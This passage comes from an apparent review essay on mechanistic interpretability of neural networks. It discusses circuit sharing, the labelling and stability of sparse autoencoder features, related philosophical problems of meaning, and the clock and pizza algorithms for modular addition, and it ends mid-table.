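Transfer in both directions shows that either circuit is enough for either set of inputs, but not that there is only one mechanism, because a circuit can contain two. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding (finding objects in boxes). In Llama, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. About 98% of its edges were in at least one of those circuits. (With a cruder way of scoring edges, the mixed circuit worked only for addition.) From the scores alone, a researcher might conclude that Llama uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

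### Why the two studies are compatible

Both studies find that one copying mechanism serves many kinds of sequence. Completing a repeated sequence is nearly the same task as the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. Replacing a common word with a rare one adds no step to the task, but adding a third person or using a longer list of boxes might.

They also summarise their results differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this could well count as transfer in one direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The subject-verb task supports this explanation. Circuits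 for rarer words were not consistently larger there, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

Neither result should be generalised too far. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found in one model, for one task, under different but defensible choices of method. Their chance-corrected agreement in function was 0.015, where 1 is perfect, so in that case the different circuits were not versions of one mechanism. Faithfulness scores may also mislead, since *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that they sometimes rank the worse of two equally large circuits higher.

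### One head with different signals

Even when the same components serve every input, the information they receive may differ between inputs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each sentence. When an attention head attends to a word, they look for a small set of *signals* without which the head would stop attending to that word. A signal is what one earlier component contributes along one direction that the head reads. They then repeat the process for the components that sent those signals.

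On the indirect object task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two orders. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording rather than by name order.

One of GPT-2's name mover heads helps explain the split. It copies the right name whether that name comes first or second, but the signals that direct its attention in the two cases point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final "to", and this match makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". This cue cannot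 work when the right name comes first, and the signals then seem to involve more general patterns of repetition.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that different edges can perform the same function. It also cites the reverse finding, that one head can perform the same function using different signals.

Opposite signals could still come from one algorithm. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, and an algorithm with a variable for that position would send one signal for "first" and another for "second". Researchers could test this by copying the signal from a sentence with one order into a sentence with the other. If this made the name mover output the wrong name, the two signals would probably be two values of one variable.

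The labels point to a larger difference, since the cues for the first name seem broader than "first item". However, a language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether their label was meaningful. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

### Where a task begins and ends

Whether a network has one mechanism or several also depends on what counts as one task. For example, the network that computes absolute values uses two units, P for positive numbers and N for negative ones. If the task is "find the absolute value", the circuit contains both units. If "copy a positive number" and "reverse the sign of a negative number" are separate tasks, the same network has two circuits, and neither works on the other's inputs.

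The indirect object task can be defined more narrowly or more broadly in the same way. GPT-2's circuit for sentences that use names leaves out some of what the model needs for sentences that use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead. When the task is defined more broadly, the circuit seems to be part of something more general. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds that part of the circuit is a procedure for copying one item from a list of options. In GPT-2 medium, about 78% of the circuit's attention heads also belong to the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

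The categories people use to sort inputs may not match the differences between a network's circuits. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for the task grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. An English sentence and a Spanish sentence with the same name order could have more similar circuits than two English sentences with different name orders.

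The answer also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds a circuit for each example of a task, then collects the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. When the units are whole components, this collection typically covers 88.6% of an example's circuit, and removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. One circuit therefore seems to serve almost all inputs, even across tasks. When the units are single neurons, the collection typically covers 3.9% of an example's circuit, so each input seems to have its own.

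Rai and colleagues propose using the network's activity to draw the boundaries. Their method, *data-driven circuit discovery*, groups examples before searching for circuits:

1. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the answer on each example.
2. For each example, keep the edges that account for 99% of the total contribution.
3. Group the examples whose lists of edges are most similar.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

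The method was not given task labels, but it put different tasks into different groups in all three models. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

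Within a task, the researchers had to specify the number of groups. An automatic rule typically produced 10 groups for tasks with only two or three variants. The method can measure how similarly a network processes two examples, but someone still has to decide how different the processing must be to count as two mechanisms.

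## Which concept a feature stands for

Researchers who agree on every part of a circuit can still disagree about what the values inside it mean. Most claims about concepts in large models depend on the labels that people or language models give features, which usually come from a *sparse autoencoder*.

### From activations to labels

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few features, has two parts. Its encoder calculates a strength for each feature on a long list and sets most of the strengths to zero. Its decoder has a direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, and adds the results. The total should match the original vector. In the standard version, which Barez and colleagues describe, training reduces the sum

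squared error + λ × (total strength of all features),

where the error is the difference between the original vector and the decoder's total, and λ is the price of using features. Other versions keep the strongest few features and set the rest to zero.

The penalty on total feature strength can determine which of two descriptions of the same vector is used. Suppose a layer has two units and the list has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and also 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but their total strengths are 7 and 5, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature.

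At this point a feature is only a numbered direction. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The researchers then check whether the label predicts which other texts activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

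A good score is only weak evidence that the network uses the concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders can yield plausible labels even for language models with random weights. This can happen because a random network preserves some of the patterns already in the text.

### Two labels that fit every sample

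Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts about hospital doctors and inactive on 100 texts about football, tax and cooking. The labels "doctor" and "hospital staff" both get a perfect score. They disagree only about texts that the sample happens to lack:

| Text about | Is the feature active? | If it stands for "doctor" | If it stands for "hospital staff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hospital surgeon | yes | active | active |
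| a football match | no | inactive | inactive |
| a hospital nurse | not tested | inactive | active |
| a village doctor | not tested | active | inactive |

Testing more random texts helps less than one might expect. If one text in 1,000 distinguishes the labels, a random sample of 200 will contain no such text 82% of the time. Deliberately choosing texts about nurses and village doctors works much better, but someone has to think of the rival label first.

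The result may also be unclear. If the feature is active on nurses at a third of its usual strength, "hospital staff" fits if we set a low threshold for counting it as active, and "doctor" fits if we set a high one. If the feature responds to three nurses out of a hundred, we could say that it stands for doctors and responds to three nurses in error, or that it stands for a slightly broader concept that includes those three.

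### Sums nobody has done

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical version of this problem in 1982, using an invented function called *quus*. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines x quus y as x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always meant quus by "+", so she should answer 5. Her past answers fit both functions, and she never gave herself any instructions about this sum. The challenge applies to every expression in the language, as Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*.

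The obvious reply is that she was disposed all along to answer 125. This reply is even stronger for a network, since we can run the network on 68 + 57, or on texts about nurses, and see what it does. Dispositions therefore rule out any rival label that implies different behavior on an input we can try.

Two of Kripke's four objections to the reply matter here. One is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and a language model also accepts texts only up to a certain length. Some function will always agree with addition on everything the model can read and differ beyond that. Researchers can probably ignore such functions, because they make no difference to anything the model will do.

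The other, more serious objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If the woman tends to forget to carry a one, her dispositions fit a strange function that includes all her errors. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means that strange function, and her answers are never mistakes.

### Horses on dark nights

Jerry Fodor called a similar difficulty the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a mental symbol occurs when someone sees a horse, but also when she sees a cow on a dark night. If the symbol means whatever causes it, then it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she is right when she applies it to the cow. A theory of meaning should imply that she is wrong.

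The same trouble arises if a state means whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is a fire. So a state that meant only the information it carried could never be mistaken. A looser, statistical notion of information allows mistakes, but then the feature carries information about both doctors and hospital staff.

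Testing the network on more inputs doesn't help with this problem, and may make it worse. Every time the feature responds to something unexpected, we can add the exception to the label. For example, if a "doctor" feature also responds to three nurses, we can relabel it "doctor, or one of these three nurses", which fits the data better.

Fodor's own solution was that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones, and not the reverse. Cows cause the "horse" symbol only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows did not. One could test this on a network by changing its weights so that the feature no longer responds to doctors, then checking whether it also stops responding to the three nurses. However, some weight changes would remove both responses and others only one, so the test needs a rule about which changes count, much as alignment maps need a rule about which translations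 count.

### Labels that no input can separate

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" or "part of a rabbit that is still attached". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing at more rabbits can't show which meaning is right.

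The linguist cannot settle what "gavagai" refers to by asking whether this gavagai is the same one as before, because the question requires a translation of "the same as". Someone who thinks the word refers to rabbit stages can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", and all the answers will still fit. Quine concluded that nothing in how people are disposed to speak determines which objects their words refer to.

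A language model receives only text, so the labels for its features have rivals of this kind too. A feature labelled "doctor" could instead be labelled "word that occurs where people write about doctors". Both labels fit every text equally well, because any text about a doctor contains such words. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask whether language models represent facts about real things or only facts about how words are distributed. If we changed every label in a model to refer to words instead of things, each step of the computation would still make sense. The two codes for the middle unit in the network that adds 1 and doubles were a small example of this.

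Neither set of labels leads to a wrong prediction about the model's output. The choice between them matters if someone wants to say that the model knows something about doctors. To support that claim, we probably need facts about how the model acquired its features or how it interacts with the world, which the activations alone don't contain.

### What the network does with a feature

So far the labels have depended on what activates a feature, but they could also take its effects into account. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies the lack of evidence about effects as a general problem with probes, which show that activations carry information about something but not that the network uses it. Interventions can provide some of this evidence.

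Suppose a text mentions "my neighbour" and we raise the strength of the doctor feature while the model reads it. If the model continues as though the neighbour has a medical degree, "doctor" looks right. If it continues as though she works night shifts on a ward, "hospital staff" looks better. This test can distinguish between labels when none of the sampled texts did. But doctors often work in hospitals, so a continuation that describes the neighbour as a doctor may also describe her as working in a hospital, and then both labels fit.

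The causes and effects of a feature may even support different labels. It might respond to all hospital staff but have the effects we would expect of "doctor". Some philosophical theories say that a state's content depends mainly on whatever produces it, and others say that it depends mainly on whatever uses it. The first kind would label this feature "hospital staff" and the second kind "doctor". More experiments would not settle the choice, since the two sides could agree on every result. (A flexible alignment map can produce the same mismatch artificially, as parasite features show.)

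### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding uses both causes and effects to determine what activations represent. She imagines a language model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which requires activations that represent each word's part of speech. Under Harding's three conditions, the activations must carry information about the part of speech, the model must use that information to judge sentences, and the activations must be capable of being wrong about a word, for example by marking "waltzes" as a verb.

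The condition about use helps explain why a model succeeds, and the condition about misrepresentation helps explain why it fails. According to Harding, a representation misrepresents an input if it makes the rest of the model treat the input as having a property it lacks.

These conditions rule out a feature that correlates with doctors but has no effects. They do not determine whether the feature stands for "doctor" or "hospital staff", because it carries information about both, the model may use it in ways that fit both, and the feature could misrepresent either. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, so leaving some choices open is not an objection to her account.

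Barez and colleagues describe a common fault of sparse autoencoders called *feature absorption*. An autoencoder may have one feature that responds to words starting with S and another that responds only to the word "short". Training penalizes using both features on "short" more than using one, so it builds part of the S direction into the "short" feature, and the S feature stays inactive on that word. The S feature could then stand for "starts with S" and be wrong about "short", or it could stand for "starts with S and isn't 'short'".

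The second label fits every case. If we always choose the label that fits best, the S feature makes no mistakes, and neither does any other feature, since we can always add the exceptions to the label. Geiger, Harding and Icard's network with one mistake raised the same problem for algorithms. They point out that we can say a network misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer the simpler description to the more exact one.

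(With absorption, the fault may lie in the autoencoder rather than the network. A probe trained to detect the first letter can still respond strongly to "short", in which case the network had the information and the autoencoder put it somewhere else.)

One good reason to prefer simpler descriptions is that a label with a list of exceptions doesn't help predict where the next exception will be. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that a larger system might treat certain outputs as errors and tend to correct them, which would make the simple algorithm an ideal that the system moves towards. The answer would then depend on how the system learns, as it does in Morrison's test of learning speed.

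But simplicity can't always decide between labels. "Doctor" is simpler than "doctor, or one of these three nurses", but about as simple as "hospital staff". What counts as simple also depends on which words we already have. Quine remarked that a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for rabbit stages. A language model that writes labels has learned from human texts, so it is far more likely to offer "doctor" than anything like quus. If networks divide the world differently from people, such labels will hide the difference.

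One could instead give up the third condition, as *Representation in large language models* does. It gives the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. Someone who drives only on highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so errors in a representation explain a failure only together with how the system uses the representation. That seems right, but misrepresentation can still be part of the explanation. Researchers who study a model's mistakes will still want to be able to say that a feature was wrong, so they will still have to prefer some simple labels to exact ones.

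### A feature for truth

Rival labels matter most when the concept is important for safety, such as truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. The classifiers worked fairly well on new topics, which suggested that the model had a feature for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that this kind of classifier generalised badly to statements containing "not".

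A rival concept that would explain this is whether the things a statement mentions are associated. Association and truth agree on simple statements such as "Paris is in France", which is true and mentions associated places, and "Paris is in Japan", which is false and mentions places that aren't associated. They differ on "Paris is not in France", which is false even though Paris and France are associated.

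In 2024, Bürger and colleagues identified two directions related to truth in several language models. On the first, true statements score high and false ones low, with or without "not". On the second, this holds only for statements without "not", and the pattern reverses for statements with it. Suppose both values are 1 for "Paris is in France" and −1 for "Paris is in Japan". A classifier trained only on such statements might add the values, which gives 2 and −2. For statements with "not", one value is 1 and the other is −1, so the sum is always 0 and doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. A classifier trained on both kinds of statement learns to use the first direction alone.

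*Representation in large language models* discusses an account of belief that requires a representation of truth to be coherent, accurate, uniform and used by the model in the right way. A feature that classifies a statement and its negation the same way is not coherent, so this account would have excluded the rival from the start.

Other candidate concepts are harder to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues, also in 2023, tested a method for finding a model's knowledge without labelled examples. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method could learn Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Alice's opinion is easy to distinguish from the truth, but popular opinion is harder. Separating it from truth requires statements that are widely accepted but false. If the feature marks such a statement as true, it may be tracking popular opinion, or it may be tracking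 truth in a model that learned the falsehood as fact. We can't tell which without some other way to find out what the model has learned.

### Whether retraining gives the same features

A label can identify a concept in the network only if there is a definite feature to label. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

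For a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. The standard for a match was not especially strict, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and concerned something else. A researcher might have reported this as a concept in the network after using the first autoencoder, but would probably have missed it with the second.

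Stability depends a lot on the method. Standard autoencoders, which penalize activation strength, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used autoencoders with fewer features, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with more training.

Gerasimov and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared almost always or almost never. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for the lower activity. Of the labels for unstable features, 39%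 mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

They also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same subspace. The autoencoders may be describing this subspace with different sets of directions, just as two people can describe positions on a floor with different but equally valid pairs of axes. If so, the network has a definite subspace for certain information but no definite set of directions within it. A researcher could then identify the subspace, but there would be no single answer to which concept each direction stands for.

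More training data also makes features more reproducible, but autoencoders need much less data to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as that one, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Label scores did not reliably rise with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. A high label score therefore does not guarantee that the feature would reappear after retraining.

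Some newer methods are designed to produce stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to start a new autoencoder, which reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic method that retrains the language model along with the autoencoder and pushes the features' directions towards right angles to one another. The retrained model's activations can then be described in terms of those features in only one way. But this creates a new network with identifiable features and doesn't show that the original had them.

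### Whether there is a right list

The size of a sparse autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If this improved the smaller one's reconstruction of activations, it had been missing information. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder had no close match in another with 768. One of the missing features responded to the phrase "make sure".

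Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be divided by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It rewrote the feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and a direction can be a sum of others even if the network never uses them separately. To show that "Einstein" is really a compound, researchers would have to find later components that use its parts on their own.

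Leask and colleagues explain such compounds by the penalty on active features. A network might represent three colours and three shapes. A list of six features, one for each colour and each shape, would need two active features to represent a blue square. A longer list of nine, one for each combination, would need only one and so incur a lower penalty. In the earlier example, the third direction, (0.6, 0.8), would stand for "blue square" if the first two stood for "blue" and "square".

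Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, think there may be a correct list of features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that one can recover the features from the vector, and that the features occur in every combination of K, at freely varying strengths. They prove that no other list of the same length can then describe the vectors exactly using K features at a time. No list of any length can do so with fewer than K, and a shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K.

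If "blue" and "square" always have the strengths 3 and 4, a single combined feature is enough to represent the blue square. If they can also have the strengths 4 and 3, the vector can be (4, 3), which is not a multiple of the combined feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), so that feature is no longer enough on its own. The theorem is consistent with the compounds that Leask and colleagues found, because real features may not vary freely enough to meet its assumption about strengths. The theorem also doesn't exclude longer lists that use K or more features, and it can't show that the assumed list exists.

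The theory predicts that an autoencoder that is too small will find the most common features, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a computer can compare them. In autoencoders with around 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly found no shared features. Some broad features that had split into narrower ones at medium sizes came back at larger sizes.

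That is evidence for a stable core of features and against the idea that features are entirely a product of the method. But 30% of the smaller autoencoders' features do not have a match at every larger size, and a large share of features are unmatched between most pairs of text collections. Williams and colleagues question whether this is a defect, since biologists describe the same organism in terms of cells, organs and molecules without asking which division is the true one. Coarse and fine features could both be useful in the same way, but this argument doesn't cover features of equal size from two runs that divide the same activations differently.

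Peng and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder cannot separate two features that always occur together in its training data, however much it is trained. For example, if every doctor in the training texts works in a hospital and every hospital worker is a doctor, the autoencoder could find one feature where the network has two.

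## Whether different networks with the same ability share a mechanism

A finding about how one network does a task applies to other networks only to the extent that their mechanisms are similar. Since the 1960s, philosophers have asked how alike the mechanisms in different brains are.

### Octopuses and corkscrews

In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were a particular human brain state, any creature in pain would need a brain in that state. Octopuses probably feel pain, and their brains are very different from ours. Putnam concluded that pain is more likely to be a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences. People can pay with coins, banknotes or cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically, so nobody could restate the laws of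 economics as laws about one kind of physical object.

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro reply that many supposed examples of multiple realisation are not real ones. On their account, the things compared must differ in how they perform their shared function. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two geared arms meet this condition. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not, because they remove corks in the same way.

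McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, suggest that neural networks may be the most plausible man-made examples so far of sophisticated cognitive functions. They accept that psychology has its own concepts, which can't be identified with types of brain state, but they deny that this lets psychologists ignore brains or networks. People can play chess with plastic pieces or coconuts, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Yet someone learning the rules by watching a game can learn a lot from seeing that the pieces in the front row all look alike. Similarly, the details of one network can be evidence about an algorithm that other networks implement differently.

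Experiments can show how often networks differ in the way Polger and Shapiro require. Researchers have studied this most closely for *modular addition*, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this account as their example of a successful explanation.

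With 12 hours, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Two standard formulas then give the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

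The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The right answer gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, each get 0.87, so a small error could change the result.

The network makes the gap larger by using several circles. On a second circle, where consecutive hours are 150 degrees apart, the right answer again scores 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score −0.87. When we add the scores from both circles, the right answer has a total score of 2, its neighbours have 0, and the best wrong answers (3 and 11) have 1. A circle's *frequency* is the number of times the sequence of hours goes round it, which is 1 for the first circle and 5 for the second.

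The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in its output scores.

### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock algorithm and reported a second one, the pizza algorithm. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

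The average of 10 and 3 is the point (0.25, 0.067), at 15 degrees. The average of 0 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, and the average of 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have their averages on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, so the network only has to identify the right slice.

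It can do this by doubling the angle, since 15 and 195 degrees both become 30. Absolute values are enough for a rough version. If the average is (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y| = 0.183 and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.095.

The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27 degrees, and the closest hour is 1.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 4 and 10 is also the centre, although the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. More generally, the pizza's scores are weaker when the two numbers are further apart. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one pizza network with a modulus of 59, one circle was enough for 33% of the sums and three were enough for 91%.

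Zhong and colleagues found the clock mainly in transformers with ordinary attention and the pizza in transformers whose attention they had fixed to treat all positions equally. In their account, the clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention makes easy, while the pizza needs absolute values, which ordinary units can compute. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other. In a pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula 75%.

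If these results are right, the clock and pizza algorithms satisfy Polger and Shapiro's condition. They produce the same answers by different operations and have different weak points. There may be other algorithms, since only 34% of the one-layer networks passed the researchers' test for circular representations. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One template for both

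*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one sum with several easier ones. For example, to find 10 + 3 modulo 12, we can use the fact that 12 is 3 × 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or by 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, so the answer is 1.

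If consecutive numbers are placed 120 degrees apart on a circle, all numbers with the same remainder after division by 3 share a position. Each such circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the groups from different circles have only one number in common. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, so no two numbers share a position, but each circle can still narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on it. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

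They tested it on networks with one to four layers. Across a wide range of settings, they could replace the neurons' activations with simple waves without reducing accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks more often used the frequencies that sort numbers into exact groups.

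McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a set of connected points, which a programmer can write using either of two data structures. The programs differ, but computer scientists call them the same algorithm. On this view, Zhong and colleagues found two implementations of one algorithm.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further and argues that the clock does not occur in practice. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the values that the neurons receive from the attention layer at one frequency. In both networks these values filled a disc, as they would if attention had only averaged the points. They would have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles.

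This is strong evidence that the two networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, and it casts some doubt on the example that Ayonrinde and Jaburi chose. But the original measurements still need an explanation. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale where 0 means it depends only on that distance. The result was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

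Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side. In these networks, the values form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, which records both angles separately. The researchers put the torus and the disc in the same family because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc, but the flattening loses information. For example, the pairs (3, 9) and (4, 10) share a point on the disc but not on the torus. This is a good reason to count the two shapes as different mechanisms when predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong.

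Some apparent variety comes from the method of analysis. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, while networks that learn modular addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that analysis finds only a few in the multiplication networks too if we write the numbers as powers of one number and order them by exponent. The networks multiply by adding these exponents on a circle. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave those remainders. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does.

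### Counting mechanisms

How many mechanisms there are for modular addition therefore depends on how much detail a description includes:

| What the description includes | Whether networks share a mechanism |
|---|---|
| Only inputs and outputs | All successful networks do |
| The use of circles to narrow down the answer | Almost all do, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How the network combines two points | There are at least two kinds, but researchers disagree about which |
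| Which frequencies it uses | Networks often differ |
| Which neurons take part | Networks differ even more |

The frequencies vary partly by chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which ones it uses.

The number of neurons depends on the training method. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with a modulus of 31 using many different methods. Every method that led to a general solution produced the same algorithm based on angles. But with a standard method, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, it spread over about 254, and accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. (These counts come from the strength of the neurons'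 outgoing connections. A measure based on removing neurons one at a time also showed a large increase.)

By Polger and Shapiro's standard, the spread-out and concentrated networks seem to differ as steel and aluminium do. The difference still matters in practice, because the spread-out networks coped better with the loss of neurons, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons. This also complicates Morrison's proposal to identify algorithms by learning speed, because these networks use the same algorithm but learn at different speeds.

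Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the level of description at which we compare them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva prove that if matching at any one level were enough, all networks with the same outputs would share a mechanism, because they match at the level that mentions only inputs and outputs. Once we choose a level, the question has a definite answer, which can be no.

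### Three language models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared language models that use about a billion parameters for each word. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a *mixture of experts*, which has about seven billion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. Xu picked out attention heads by which words they attend to, then replaced their outputs with averages. On the indirect object task, this changed the share of right answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

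| Heads removed | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
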